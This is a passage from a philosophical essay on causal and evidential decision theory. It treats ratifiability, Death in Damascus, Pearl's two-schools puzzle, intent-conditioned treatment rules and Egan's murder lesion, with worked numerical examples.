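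Now suppose that whatever makes one prisoner slip almost always makes the other slip the same way. A prisoner who has decided to confess but stays silent can expect the other to stay silent too, which means one year in prison instead of the four he can expect if he confesses. Confessing is therefore no longer ratifiable. Silence is ratifiable, because a prisoner who has decided on silence but confesses can expect the other to confess too. The test now recommends silence, which Jeffrey was sure was wrong.

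Sobel thinks Jeffrey gave up for a weak reason. The slips have to be things like strokes and truth drugs, and it is hard to see why one prisoner should expect to have a stroke only if the other does. That seems right about strokes but less convincing about moods or nerves, which could affect two similar people in similar ways. Sobel accepts that the example is possible, which is enough for it to serve as a counterexample.

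A revised test avoids the problem. Skyrms and Harper both define an option as ratifiable if it has the best expected *effects* given the beliefs of someone who has learned that they will choose it. A prisoner who learns that they will stay silent becomes nearly certain that the other will too, in which case confessing would set the first prisoner free. Silence therefore fails the test and confessing passes, however the slips are related, because under this test a departure from the choice doesn't count as evidence about the other prisoner.

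To apply the revised test, we have to judge which states the act can't influence, and Jeffrey had hoped to avoid such causal judgments. Skyrms points out that anyone who has made that judgment can find the best act more simply with the causal formula. Ratifiability is still a useful check on whether an option will look best once chosen, but it doesn't let evidentialists reach causal answers without causal assumptions.

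The revised test also resembles the intent-conditioned rule, which compares effects given an inclination instead of a final choice. The next section covers this resemblance.

### The resting point

A CDT agent in Tereza's position doesn't have to swing between the two cities forever. Suppose she revises her probability of fleeing gradually, raising it while fleeing looks better and lowering it while staying does. If f is that probability, then d = 0.99f + 0.01(1 − f), and the values are:

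| Probability of fleeing | Probability of Death in Aleppo | Value of staying | Value of fleeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.892 | 8.92 | 0.08 |
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 5.00 | 4.00 |
| 0.449 | 0.450 | 4.50 | 4.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.108 | 1.08 | 7.92 |

When her probability of fleeing is above 0.449, she leans toward staying, and when it is below, she leans toward fleeing, so she ends up at 0.449 wherever she begins. Armendt notes that if she revises this probability continuously, she never swings back and forth. She would pack and unpack, as in the familiar picture, only if she revised it in large steps.

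Khan gives the resting point as a 0.474 probability of fleeing, citing a method of James Joyce's and a reliability of 0.99, but Khan's own payoffs don't produce a tie there. At 0.474, Death is in Aleppo with probability 0.475, so staying in Damascus is worth 4.75 and fleeing to Aleppo 4.25, and a causal reasoner would still lean toward Damascus. If f is the probability of fleeing, a tie requires 0.01 + 0.98f = 0.45, which gives f = 0.44/0.98, or 0.449. If Death never makes mistakes, the tie is at 0.45. The figure of 0.474 would be correct if the journey reduced the payoff by half a point.

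Suppose the fare is the original one and Tereza can let a biased coin decide where she goes. Death's chance of going to Aleppo depends on the coin's bias but not on how it lands. If f is the coin's chance of sending her to Aleppo, her average result is 0.1 + 18.6f − 19.6f², which is highest at f = 0.474. A coin with that bias has the best evidential value, while a causal reasoner stops at a probability of 0.449. The average results are nearly the same (4.51 and 4.50).

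Harper treats the case as a game in which Death wants to win, and gives Damascus a small advantage, a chance to visit one's mother. Harper recommends yet another coin, a fair one, as the safest choice because it guarantees the same average wherever Death goes. With Tereza's payoffs that average is 4.5. Harper adds that a deliberating agent would also settle on a probability of one half for staying. That is true when the two cities are equally attractive, but in the version with the mother, staying and leaving have equal value when the probability of staying is about 0.525.

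Skyrms derives the tie without having the agent lean back and forth. In the Mean Demon problem, a demon has predicted the agent's choice and made that option the worse one. Skyrms proves that agents who know they will maximize expected utility, and know how they will break ties, must already be sure of choosing a ratifiable option. The Mean Demon problem has no ratifiable option, so agents facing it can't know both how they will break ties and that they will maximize expected utility. If they don't know how they will break ties, only one set of beliefs is consistent with the other assumptions, and it makes the two acts equally good. In Tereza's case, she must assign a probability of 0.45 to Death being in Aleppo.

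None of this settles which city she should be in tomorrow. According to Soares and Levinstein (2017), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Joyce holds that at the tie she may choose either city or toss a coin of any bias. Frank Arntzenius holds that CDT determines only what she should believe about her choice. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that Arntzenius and David Wallace's defense of mixed decisions often relies on a mistaken way of calculating expected utility, and tentatively prefers Joyce's approach.

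Whether the resting point is good advice depends largely on what Death can predict. If Death can't predict the coin, about half the people who toss it survive. But if Tereza picks a city without a coin, and Death predicts 99% of such picks, people who stay average 0.1 and people who flee average −0.9. A group of whom 44.9% flee would average about −0.35, although each member expected 4.5 at the moment of the tie. That is worse than the 0.1 average for a group of evidentialists who all stay.

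Soares and Levinstein press this point with an example of Ahmed's. Life is worth $1,000, travel is free, and Death predicts everything perfectly except one truly random coin, which costs $1. People who buy the coin and follow it survive half the time, for an average of $499, and everybody else dies. Yet an agent who follows CDT doesn't buy the coin. Whatever they believe about where Death is, at least one city has a causal value of $500 or more, so the coin looks like a waste of a dollar.

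The causal theorist is right that each person who died would have lived in the other city. But these people knew beforehand that they would die if they picked a city themselves, so it is hard to believe that they should have kept the dollar. The coin helps here, as it did against the casino camera, because it stops the hidden factor from influencing the act.

### Closing the gap doesn't settle it

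In Huttegger's model, the act gradually stops being evidence as the agent reflects, and every player who finished reflecting took both boxes. Khan applies the model to Tereza and finds that the result depends on where she starts.

Let s be her probability that Death is in Aleppo if she stays, and t her probability that Death is there if she flees. The evidential values are

V(stay) = 10s

V(flee) = 9 × (1 − t) − t = 9 − 10t

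These are equal when s + t = 0.9. If the sum is larger, staying looks better, and if it is smaller, fleeing does. In the three-dimensional space of s, t and the probability of fleeing, the states where the options tie form a flat surface, which Khan calls the plane of indifference.

As Tereza learns about her own beliefs and desires, s and t move toward each other until they meet. Khan thinks the most reasonable meeting point is halfway, since both reflect the same fact about Death's reliability and there is no reason to trust one more than the other. On this path, which is the shortest to independence, s rises exactly as much as t falls, so their sum stays the same and Tereza never crosses the plane. She ends up staying if the sum was above 0.9 and fleeing if it was below.

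If Death's reliability is 0.99 for both choices, s is 0.01 and t is 0.99. Their sum is 1, so they meet at 0.5. Staying is then worth 5 and fleeing 4, so Tereza stays. If Death is instead right about 99% of people who stay but only 85% of those who flee, the sum is 0.86 and they meet at 0.43. Fleeing is then worth 4.7 and staying 4.3, so she flees. In general, she flees if Death is more than ten percentage points better at predicting people who stay than people who flee.

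That policy isn't unreasonable, but an EDT agent would have followed it without any reflection. The shortest path doesn't change the difference between the two evidential values, which is 10(s + t) − 9, so the self-knowledge Tereza acquires has no effect on her choice.

The starting point doesn't matter in this way in Newcomb's problem, because the comparison there depends on the difference between the two probabilities instead of their sum, and reflection closes the difference by any route. In geometric terms, Newcomb's plane of indifference is parallel to the states of independence and lies to one side of them, while Tereza's cuts through them at a right angle. Khan proves that this holds for a general table of payoffs. If surviving is worth a, dying is worth b and fleeing costs c, the tie comes where

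s + t = (a − b − c)/(a − b)

If the fare is 3 points instead of 1, for example, the boundary falls from 0.9 to 0.7, and fewer starting points lead Tereza to flee.

Other paths can cross the plane. If Tereza kept t at 0.99 and raised s to match it, she would stay, and if she kept s at 0.01 and lowered t, she would flee. To finish at the causal theorist's resting point, she would have to reach independence exactly where both probabilities are 0.45, and arrive with the right probability of fleeing. Khan reasonably finds this contrived. (The correction from 0.474 to 0.449 moves the target but makes it no easier to hit.)

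The two theories may no longer disagree once she has finished. When s and t are both 0.5, the causal formula also gives 5 for staying and 4 for fleeing, so CDT and EDT both recommend staying. The instability is gone too. Staying is ratifiable because deciding to stay is no longer evidence that Death is in Damascus.

The causal theorist objects to her beliefs. She began by believing that Death foresees such choices 99% of the time. Now she is certain that she will stay, yet she thinks there is an even chance that Death will look for her in Aleppo. A causal reasoner who keeps trusting Death's record never ends up with this combination of beliefs.

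### The Popcorn Problem

Neither option dominates in Sobel's Popcorn Problem, where a subliminal sign tends to send a suggestible filmgoer to the lobby when there is popcorn to buy. Sobel describes the probabilities only as nearly 1 or nearly 0, so the numbers here are illustrative. They cover 1,000 evenings:

| | Popcorn for sale | Sold out |
|---|---|---|
| Goes to the lobby | 19 evenings, worth 10 each | 1 evening, worth −10 |
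| Stays seated | 1 evening, worth −2 | 979 evenings, worth 0 each |

There was popcorn on 20 evenings, or 2%. Under CDT, going is worth 0.02 × 10 − 0.98 × 10 = −9.6 and staying seated is worth −0.04, so the filmgoer should stay seated. Under EDT, going is worth 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9, because there was popcorn on 19 of the 20 evenings when the filmgoer went. Staying seated is worth about zero.

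Jeffrey's ratifiability test doesn't help the evidentialist. Suppose the filmgoer has made a final decision to go. That decision makes it very likely that there is popcorn, and if a falling light fixture then prevented the trip, that would not be evidence that the popcorn had sold out. Going is therefore ratifiable. If the filmgoer has instead made a final decision to stay seated but walks to the lobby anyway, the natural explanation is that the sign was flashing. Going still looks like excellent news, so staying seated isn't ratifiable.

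This link between slips and states is to be expected, unlike the matching strokes in the prisoners' case, because the sign works by getting people out of their seats. Harper's rule does better. Both options are ratifiable by the causal version of the test, and the rule then picks the one with the higher causal value at the outset, which is staying seated.

Removing the correlation doesn't guarantee the right act either. Let p be the probability of popcorn if the filmgoer goes and q its probability if they don't. EDT favors going when 20p + 2q > 10. At independence, p and q are equal, and EDT favors going if their shared value exceeds 10/22, or about 45%. As in Tereza's case, EDT can therefore favor either act at independence, depending on that value.

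In Sobel's version, the correlation fades only once the filmgoer is nearly certain of going. At 99% certainty of going, the probability of popcorn is about 94%. If p and q meet at that probability, going wins by 8.8 to −1.9. If they meet halfway between 95% and 0.1%, at about 48%, going still wins narrowly. The filmgoer stays seated only if they meet somewhere lower, such as at the original 2%.

An evidentialist could again use the tickle defense, this time with the agent's own reasoning as the tickle, to insist that the chance of finding popcorn is 2%. In Sobel's version, the filmgoer goes to the lobby because of a calculation that comes out the same whether or not the sign is flashing. Someone who acted on it on each of 1,000 evenings would find popcorn 20 times. The 95% figure comes from evenings when the filmgoer went because of the sign, so a filmgoer who recognizes that the calculation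 is the reason for going should ignore that figure.

The reply works as long as the filmgoer expects to go. Going is then no evidence of popcorn, and EDT recommends staying seated. But once the filmgoer expects reasoning to keep them in their seat, only the sign is likely to get them up. Going would again be strong evidence of popcorn, and EDT favors it by nine points. An evidentialist who gives this reply to the Popcorn Problem is therefore in Tereza's position, where each of the two options looks worse once chosen.

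## The two schools: which inclination counts?

Tereza can't settle on a city because Death has predicted her choice. In Pearl's puzzle about two schools, students get into the same kind of loop simply by reading a study.

The study compares school A with school B. A lottery assigns 200 randomly selected students, 100 to each school. Another 200 choose for themselves, and 100 pick each school. A year later they all take the same state exam. Everyone who chose their own school fails, whichever one they picked. Half of the lottery students at each school pass.

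Pearl suggests one possible explanation. School A neglects math, school B neglects history, and the exam requires both. Students choose the school that teaches the subject they are already good at, so they never learn the other one. The lottery sends half of them to the school that teaches their weaker subject, and those students pass.

Now take Joe, who is about to enroll at A. Let q be the pass rate at B among students inclined toward A. About half of the lottery students at B were inclined toward A. The other half were inclined toward B, and the free-choice results show that such students fail there. So

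0.5 = 0.5q + 0.5 × 0

and q = 1. Everyone inclined toward A would pass at B, and by the same calculation everyone inclined toward B would pass at A. This is the algebra that revealed the casino's missing payouts.

The answer is at the limit of what is possible. If 60% of the lottery students had passed at B, q would be an impossible 1.2, which would mean that the lottery students and the free choosers were not comparable groups. Dawid and Senn (2023) derive this check in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* and doubt that the groups in real data are often comparable. The calculation requires both groups to have the same mix of intentions, an assumption they call "vital but highly questionable". Pearl meets it by selecting both groups at random. But even the two halves of one arthritis trial enrolled noticeably different patients under nearly identical protocols, and patients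 taking the same drug fared differently in each half.

### Joe's loop

Suppose Joe is about to choose A when he reads the results. They imply that he should choose B instead. But then he is a B-chooser, and B-choosers would have done better at A. Whichever school he settles on, the results seem to favor the other, so he might as well toss a coin.

Pearl responds to the dilemma by arguing that the free choosers' results may not apply to a student who takes the study into account, because the free choosers went by their impressions of the two schools. A student who dismisses the study, saying "I am special, I know how to maneuver around exams", is just like the free choosers and will fail as they did. The dilemma therefore troubles only students who accept the data, and accepting it makes them different from the students it came from.

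Pearl concludes that Joe should switch to B if he was about to choose A. But when asking whether Joe should switch after realizing how futile his choices seem, Pearl answers "We do not know", because the realization may have made him different.

If Pearl's explanation of the results is correct, Joe should switch to B and stay there. He is good at history and needs math, and thinking about the study doesn't change that. The B-choosers who failed were good at math, and choosing B doesn't make Joe one of them. Flipping a coin to decide would cut his chance of passing from 100% to 50%.

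But a different story fits the same 400 results. In it, an examiner foresees each student's choice, as the casino camera does, but can't foresee the outcome of a lottery. The examiner sets each student a paper on whatever the chosen school neglects, and lottery students get the paper meant for the school they would have chosen. As before, all the free choosers fail and half of the lottery students pass. If Joe reasons his way to B, the examiner will have foreseen it and set a history paper, which he will fail, so the coin is now his best option.

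So Pearl's "yes" depends on an openly stated assumption that the results can't test: Joe would do as well at B after choosing it as a similar student whom the lottery sent there. If this holds for every student who reads the study, it answers the second question too. Nobody inclined toward A fails at B, including those who would have gone around the loop if they had seen the results. Doubt about the second answer is reasonable only if reading the study changes something that affects the exam, such as Joe's confidence or the examiner's prediction. But Joe has to read the study to make even the first switch for himself, so the confident "yes" is easier to defend as advice from someone else who has read it.

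### First inclinations and revised intentions

With less extreme numbers, second thoughts could matter even without an examiner. Suppose 20% of the free choosers pass, and half of the lottery students still do. Then 0.5 = 0.5q + 0.5 × 0.2, so q = 0.8. Of 100 students inclined toward A, 20 would pass at A and 80 at B.

These 100 students now read the results. Eighty decide to switch to B, and 20 decide to stay with A anyway. They all had the same inclination before they saw the study, but their intentions now differ. The 20 who stay might know something about themselves and be exactly the 20 who would pass at A, or they might be stubborn and have the same chances as everybody else.

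| Policy | Passes if the 20 know something | Passes if the 20 are merely stubborn |
|---|---|---|
| Send all 100 to B | 80 | 80 |
| Let each follow their revised intention | 100 | 68 |

The original study would have the same results in both cases, because nobody in it revised their intention. It supports one correction, from the school a student first inclines toward to the other one, but provides no evidence on whether the student's second thoughts improve on that correction.

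A second study could provide it. Researchers would record each student's first inclination, show them the results, record the revised intention, and only then hold a lottery. They would then have a pass rate at both schools for each of the four combinations of first inclination and revised intention. Stensrud, Laurendeau and Sarvet (2024), in *Optimal regimes for algorithm-assisted human decision-making*, likewise conclude that to learn whether doctors make good final decisions after getting advice from an algorithm, researchers would have to measure the doctors' intentions both before and after the advice. The second study would again support only one correction, this time to the revised intention, because students who read its results would revise their intentions again, and nobody would have measured those new intentions.

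Repeated decisions raise the same problem. *Optimal sequential decision-making with initiation regimes* describes a trial in which patients make their own choices until a lottery moves them into randomized treatment. The trial doesn't show what they would have intended after being overruled. The paper warns that asking them may not help, because people whose intentions are repeatedly overruled may not report them reliably.

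Bareinboim and colleagues count only the last intention before the act. This convention worked for gamblers whom researchers interrupted before anyone had told them about the casino. But Joe has read the study, so his last intention before enrolling is to go to B. Treating that as his inclination would group him with the students who wanted B all along and send him back to A. He has to use an intention that he formed the way the people in the data formed theirs, even if he has since changed his mind.

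As a practical remedy, Stensrud and colleagues suggest asking people what they would have intended if they had not received the study's results. Joe can answer that he would have chosen A, and his answer needn't change when he decides on B. They also point out that people who learn that their intentions were right have no reason to form them differently in the future, whereas people who learn that they should have done the opposite probably will.

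### Ratifiability as a treatment effect

The series of studies could stop if students reached a decision that held up among people who had made the same decision. That is the idea of ratifiability, which requires an option to look best even on the supposition that one has finally decided on it. If D is the final decision, option a is ratifiable when, for every alternative b,

E[Y_a | D = a] ≥ E[Y_b | D = a]

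Moving both terms to one side gives

E[Y_a − Y_b | D = a] ≥ 0

The left side is the effect of treatment on the treated (ETT) for people who chose a. An option is ratifiable when the people who choose it would not have gained on average by switching. The students who chose A have a pass rate of 0 and would have had a pass rate of 1 with B, so choosing A isn't ratifiable, and neither is choosing B. In the version of the nap story where naps help carriers, both options are ratifiable because each group does better with the act it was inclined toward.

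A formula in *Adaptive Decision Making via Entropy Minimization* (2018) has the same form, with costs in place of benefits. It uses the probability of each state given that the agent chooses a to calculate the expected cost of every option, including the ones the agent didn't choose. If Joe chooses A, he is certainly good at history, so he would pass the exam with B but not with A.

Stensrud and colleagues show that the test is simpler when there are only two options. Option a passes if the average outcome when people choose freely is at least as good as the average if everyone did b. The people who choose b get the same outcome either way, so any difference comes from the people who choose a. At the schools, the average is 0% under free choice and 50% if everyone goes to B, so A fails.

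Jeffrey's original test matches the ETT only under an assumption about slips. Because it conditions on the act as well as the decision, it replaces E[Y_b | D = a] with

E[Y | A = b, D = a]

The two are equal if, among people who decide on a, those who slip would do no better or worse at b than those who don't. Suppose that 100 students decide on A, of whom 20 would pass there and 80 would pass at B. Five of them, who are so disorganized that they would fail anywhere, miss A's enrollment deadline and end up at B. Jeffrey's test compares a pass rate of 21% (20 of the 95 who reach A) with one of 0% (none of the five at B), so A passes the test. The version that Skyrms and Harper prefer uses the pass rates that all 100 would have at each school. It compares 20% with 80%, so A fails the test. Of the two tests, only theirs matches the ETT however the slips arise.

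The intent-conditioned rule makes the same comparison as the ratifiability test, but applies it only once. If Joe is inclined toward A, the rule recommends B and stops. The ratifiability test treats that recommendation as a new decision and checks it again, so Joe gets no stable answer unless the test recommends the same school he enters. He loops because he runs the test on data about first inclinations as though they were data about final decisions.

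### Advising someone else

A registrar who sees the students' application forms doesn't have Joe's problem. If Pearl's explanation is right, the registrar can send A's applicants to B and B's applicants to A, and they will all pass. The registrar's decision isn't a new inclination of the student's, so it doesn't feed back into the calculation.

Dawid (2020), in *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality*, provides a way to describe the difference by separating the treatment someone intends for a patient from the treatment the patient gets. The intention comes first and the treatment can't change it, so it is an ordinary covariate, like the patient's age. On this account, the ETT is the effect of treatment on those *selected* for treatment, and describing it doesn't require two potential outcomes for the same person. *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for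 Statistical Causality* (2023) points out that Dawid's approach can't express the ETT without the intention variable.

Dawid's example is a person with a headache deciding whether to take aspirin. To learn from other people's headaches, she needs data on people who are exchangeable with her, meaning that she would make the same predictions about them as about herself if they all took the same treatment. If the people in the data mostly took aspirin for evening headaches, which last longer, their intention to take it is a sign of a long headache. But she typically has no intended treatment yet, because she is still deciding. Even if she has one, ordinary records supply only half of the comparison, as with the nap. An adviser with experimental data avoids both difficulties, because the intention of the person being advised is already fixed while the adviser is deciding.

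Dawid and Senn show how much an adviser can gain by asking. They rework an example by Scott Mueller and Pearl in which a trial gives the same results for men and women: 49% recover with treatment and 21% without it. In ordinary practice 70% of each sex want the treatment and get it. Combining the trial with records of ordinary practice gives these recovery rates:

| Patient | If treated | If untreated |
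|---|---|---|
| Man who wants treatment | 70% | 0% |
| Man who doesn't | 0% | 70% |
| Woman who wants treatment | 27% | 0% |
| Woman who doesn't | 100% | 70% |

A doctor who has only the trial results should treat everyone, and 49% will recover. If the doctor asks the men what they want and does it, the men's recovery rate rises to 70%. Asking the women makes no difference, because treatment is better for them whatever they want. Dawid and Senn reject the counterfactual reasoning that Mueller and Pearl built on these numbers, but they agree with them that an observed intention can improve decisions "just like any other covariate".

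An adviser can also be a machine. In *Sequential Counterfactual Decision-Making Under Confounded Reward* (2022), a driver called Doc turns the steering wheel, and a computer called Rob senses which way he is turning and makes the final decision. Rob can learn how Doc's intended turns relate to crashes, provided it senses them accurately and the road conditions don't change before it intervenes. The paper shows this for a single turn and leaves open whether the same holds for a series of turns.

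Stensrud and colleagues apply the idea to intensive care. Before an algorithm makes a recommendation, someone asks the doctor, "if you were to choose, would you transfer the patient to an ICU?" The best rule that uses the answer along with the patient's records does at least as well on average as the doctor alone. Depending on the patient, it recommends the same treatment whatever the doctor intends, the treatment the doctor intends, or the opposite.

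Doctors may prefer not to reveal their intentions, so the algorithm could display its recommendation for each possible intention. This works well when the recommendation is the same for both intentions or agrees with whatever the doctor intends. But a doctor who reads "transfer the patient only if you weren't going to" is in Joe's position. The doctor can use this advice only by applying it to the intention they had before reading it.

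Advisers can lose their advantage too if the people they advise learn what they are doing. Suppose 30 of every 100 students find out that the registrar swaps the applications, so they apply to the school they don't want. The registrar sends them to the school they want, and they fail. If more than half the students did this, the lottery would have a higher pass rate than the registrar.

### Asking for the reason

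The registrar could avoid this problem by asking students why they prefer a school. "I'm good at history" is more useful than "A" because it stays true when Joe changes his mind. Once the hidden cause is known, the inclination it produced adds no information. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) makes a related point about computer programs. A program's interface defines its possible inputs, so a learner with access to the program can probably see the causes of its decisions.

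Stensrud and colleagues recommend looking for the cause whenever people's intentions are informative, especially if the best policy is to oppose them. In their example, the 19th-century physician Ignaz Semmelweis noticed that childbed fever was more often killing women whom doctors had sent to elite teaching wards because they expected complications. Sending these women elsewhere would have saved lives. But Semmelweis found that they were the most likely to need surgery, often from physicians who had come straight from autopsies without washing their hands. Handwashing made the elite wards safer, which was better than reversing every admission.

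Plečko, Okanović and colleagues (2026), in *Confounder Detection via Treatment Intent*, propose a systematic way to ask. They begin with intensive care patients whom doctors put on mechanical ventilators. In three large databases, the estimated ETT suggests that ventilation increased deaths among the patients who received it, even after adjusting for age, severity of illness and other recorded facts. Experts would strongly reject that conclusion. Doctors probably ventilated patients who were sicker in ways the databases don't record.

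The doctors must have had access to whatever they were responding to when they decided. The researchers therefore suggest showing a doctor two patients whose records look alike, one ventilated and one not, and asking why the decisions differed. Since the recorded facts match, the doctor has to mention something else, such as how hard one patient was struggling to breathe. This is easier than asking a doctor to list every unrecorded cause of both ventilation and death.

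The first test on real patients used clinical notes in place of doctors. The researchers matched 2,000 pairs of patients and trained a language model to predict ventilation from the records and notes. They then removed one medical condition at a time from the ventilated patient's notes, and kept the condition as a candidate if the predicted probability of ventilation fell by more than one percentage point. They judged 17 of the 20 most frequent conditions to be highly plausible causes, including pneumonia and fluid around the lungs. Yet adjusting for these conditions didn't significantly change the estimated ETT, and ventilation still appeared to harm the patients who received it.

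Plečko and colleagues suspect that the notes were too incomplete, since they include even important conditions for only a minority of patients. Doctors might do better, but only if they know what influenced them. The researchers acknowledge that the method would fail for decisions based on tacit or subconscious cues, which is the difficulty Lewis raised for the tickle defense. In such cases, a doctor's intention can carry information that their explanation leaves out.

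## The murder lesion: an urge that predicts failure

A doctor's intention to ventilate a patient can show how sick the patient is. An intention can also show that the intended act would fail. *Some Counterexamples to Causal Decision Theory* (Egan 2005, published in the *Philosophical Review* in 2007) uses two cases of this kind to argue that CDT gives bad advice.

In the murder lesion problem, Mary is deciding whether to shoot her rival, Alfred. Killing him would be very good for her. Missing would be very bad, because Alfred always finds out about failed attempts and resents them. If she doesn't shoot, her life stays much the same. Mary has practiced at a shooting range and her gun is accurate, so she thinks that if she were to shoot, she would probably hit. But she also knows about a brain lesion that tends to make people attempt murder and aim badly when they do. Most people who shoot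 have this lesion, so most of them miss.

The Psychopath Button, which Egan credits to David Braddon-Mitchell, has the same structure. Paul can press a button that kills every psychopath. He would prefer a world without psychopaths, but he would much rather live alongside them than die. He doesn't think he is a psychopath, but he is confident that only a psychopath would press the button.

Egan thinks it is irrational for Mary to shoot or for Paul to press, since either of them could expect the act to turn out worse than doing nothing. CDT seems to recommend both acts. Mary initially thinks that she probably won't shoot and probably doesn't have the lesion, and the causal formula uses those beliefs to evaluate both shooting and not shooting. The same feature of CDT gives the answer most philosophers prefer in the smoking lesion problem. But smoking adds ten points whether or not the smoker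 has the lesion, while shooting helps Mary only if she doesn't have it. Evidence about whether she has the lesion is therefore evidence about what shooting would do, which even a causal theorist has to take into account.

Egan reports that some people don't share the intuition about Mary but nearly everyone shares the one about Paul. *Egan and Agents* mentions informal polls in which philosophers untrained in decision theory strongly agreed that Paul shouldn't press. Egan had already rejected EDT because of the smoking lesion, and had no third theory to offer.

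### Opposing the urge

The numbers here are illustrative, with payoffs from Joyce (2012), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*. A hit is worth 10 points, a miss −30 and refraining 0. One person in five has the lesion. People with it always miss, and everyone else always hits. An inclination to shoot has probability 0.9 in people with the lesion and 0.1 in people without it. A population of 1,000 people in Mary's position then divides as follows:

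| Group | Inclined to shoot | Inclined to refrain |
|---|---|---|
| Lesion (200), would miss | 180 | 20 |
| No lesion (800), would hit | 80 | 720 |

If p is Mary's probability of having the lesion, shooting is worth 10 − 40p, so it is better than refraining whenever p is below 25%. Given her initial beliefs, p is 20%, so shooting is worth +2. Under a simple version of CDT, which ignores her inclination, she should shoot.

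Suppose she notices an inclination to shoot. Of the 260 people with that inclination, 180 have the lesion (69%), so shooting is worth about −17.7. If she notices an inclination to refrain, the probability of the lesion is only 20 in 740 (2.7%), and shooting is worth about +8.9. Under the intent-conditioned rule, she should therefore do the opposite of what she feels like doing, just as the gamblers in the casino should.

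| Policy | Average result |
|---|---|
| Follow the urge | −4.6 |
| Always refrain | 0 |
| Always shoot | 2 |
| Oppose the urge | 6.6 |

Someone who could see the lesion on a brain scan would average 8, so the urge provides most of the useful information. An EDT agent who knows only how shooters usually fare would always refrain. Once that agent notices the urge, it makes the same choice as an agent following the intent-conditioned rule, provided the lesion affects the choice only through the urge.

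### A lesion that gives people nerve

That condition may not hold. Egan's lesion causes murder *attempts*, and in Joyce's version it strengthens people's nerve enough for them to pull the trigger. Someone who starts out reluctant and then resolves to shoot may be able to do so only because of the lesion.

Suppose all 740 reluctant people learn that they should shoot. Of the 20 with the lesion, 18 shoot, but only 8 of the other 720 can. Among these 26 shooters, the probability of having the lesion is 69%, the same as among people who wanted to shoot from the start, and the average result is again −17.7. The advice was supposed to produce an average of 6.6 across the population. Even if none of the other 260 people shoot, the result is 8 hits and 18 misses, an average of about −0.5, so the population would have done better without the advice.

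As with the casino camera, an experiment that randomized the choice among people with the same urge would not reveal the problem, because a coin flip would determine who shoots, instead of the courage that the lesion provides. The intent-conditioned rule would still recommend shooting, while an EDT agent who conditioned on both the reluctance and the final act would refrain.

A weaker influence on the final choice might not matter. If the same 18 people with the lesion shoot, the shooters as a group come out ahead as long as more than 54 of the 720 people without it (7.5%) shoot too. So besides knowing that the lesion affects final choices, Mary needs to know how many people without the lesion can overcome their reluctance.

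If she instead treated her resolve to shoot as a new inclination and applied the rule again, she would be in the same loop as Joe was with his two schools. Joyce's reply to Egan starts from this kind of instability.

### Joyce's hole card

Joyce denies that, under CDT, Mary should shoot on the basis of her initial beliefs. Mary should always evaluate the acts by her current probabilities, but act on that evaluation only if those probabilities reflect all the freely available evidence about what her acts would cause. Joyce calls this requirement Full Information.

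Suppose a blackjack player has seen one of her two cards but not the other, the hole card. She should stand if her cards total 17 or more and take another card otherwise. Without looking, she calculates a 40% chance of having at least 17, so taking a card has the higher expected value. The calculation is correct, but it would be silly to act on it when she could look at the hole card for free.

Mary calculates that shooting is worth +2, and the fact that it currently looks better to her than refraining is itself evidence. She regards herself as free to do what she thinks best, so she becomes more confident that she will shoot. This raises her probability that she has the lesion, which lowers the value she assigns to shooting, so she calculates again. She has taken in all the evidence only when she would learn nothing new by recalculating, which happens when shooting and refraining are both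 worth zero.

At that point her probability of having the lesion is 25%. If the 69% and 2.7% figures describe people's final choices, she reaches that point when she is about 34% sure that she will shoot. This is a resting point like Tereza's in Damascus, and here too Joyce permits either act or a coin toss.

The reply applies only if finding an act attractive is evidence about the lesion. Joyce describes a version in which it isn't. A device in Mary's brain switches into the lesion state one time in five, at random, at the moment of choice. She is then in the same position as someone with a healthy brain and a gun that misfires 20% of the time, and she should take the gamble.

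The reasoning is much the same if the lesion produces only the initial urge and Mary has noticed that she is reluctant. Nothing she thinks afterward bears on whether she has the lesion, so the probability stays at 2.7% and Full Information lets her shoot without further deliberation. Here the intent-conditioned rule and Joyce's version of CDT both recommend shooting. They differ when later deliberation provides new evidence about the lesion. In that case she should still shoot under the rule, but Joyce says the two acts tie.

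It is less clear why the calculation should count as evidence. Everyone who starts with Mary's figures gets +2, with or without the lesion. If all 1,000 people reasoned as Joyce describes, they would all assign themselves a 25% probability of having the lesion, although only 200 of them (20%) have it. The tie makes sense for someone who thinks that leaning toward shooting sets her apart from the others, but less sense if she thinks they are all doing the same arithmetic.

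Joyce would probably answer that Mary can't keep her initial beliefs. A perfectly rational agent who considers herself free could never think that shooting is best while expecting not to shoot, so on this view Egan's description of Mary is faulty. Schwarz made a related point about the Psychopath Button in 2021. If CDT recommends pressing and only psychopaths press, a reflective agent who follows CDT can't stay confident that she isn't a psychopath. This is a good objection to stipulating Mary's beliefs about what she will do, but not to stipulating how common the lesion is in the population, since that doesn't depend on what the characters think of themselves.

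### Foreseeable regret

Arntzenius (2008), in *No Regrets*, agrees with Joyce about where deliberation should end but thinks that cases like Egan's expose a real fault in CDT. Arntzenius proposes that a rational person should not be able to foresee regretting a decision, arguing that a person's later self is like a friend with the same goals and better information, whose advice it would be foolish to ignore.

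EDT violates the principle in Newcomb's problem. Suppose a player types "one box" into a computer and then sees what is in the opaque box before anyone carries out the instruction. Whether the box is full or empty, the player will wish they had typed "both", and they know this in advance. A causal reasoner who typed "both" will not regret it in either case.

The causal reasoner has the same trouble with the Psychopath Button. In Arntzenius's version, pressing is worth −100 to a psychopath and 10 to anyone else, and not pressing is worth 0. Johnny thinks he has a 1% chance of being a psychopath, but he would raise that to 90% if he learned that he would press and lower it to zero if he learned that he wouldn't. Pressing is worth 8.9 on his initial beliefs, −89 once he is sure he will press, and 10 once he is sure he won't. He will therefore regret either decision as soon as he has made it.

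Arntzenius therefore adds a requirement to CDT, that a rational person's probabilities must be at a resting point when deliberation ends. For Johnny, this means a probability of 1/11 of being a psychopath and about 10% of pressing. (Arntzenius prints 9/110 for the first figure, but pressing would still be ahead by one point there.)

Joyce thinks that CDT needs no such addition, and that an act can be rational even if the agent knows they will regret it. For Joyce, regret matters only if it is warranted, meaning that the other act really would have been better. At the tie, Mary thinks there is a 25% chance that shooting would leave her 30 points worse off than refraining, and a 75% chance that refraining would leave her 10 points worse off than shooting. The expected loss is 7.5 points either way. Her expected utilities already include these possible losses, so Joyce argues that counting the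 regret separately would count it twice.

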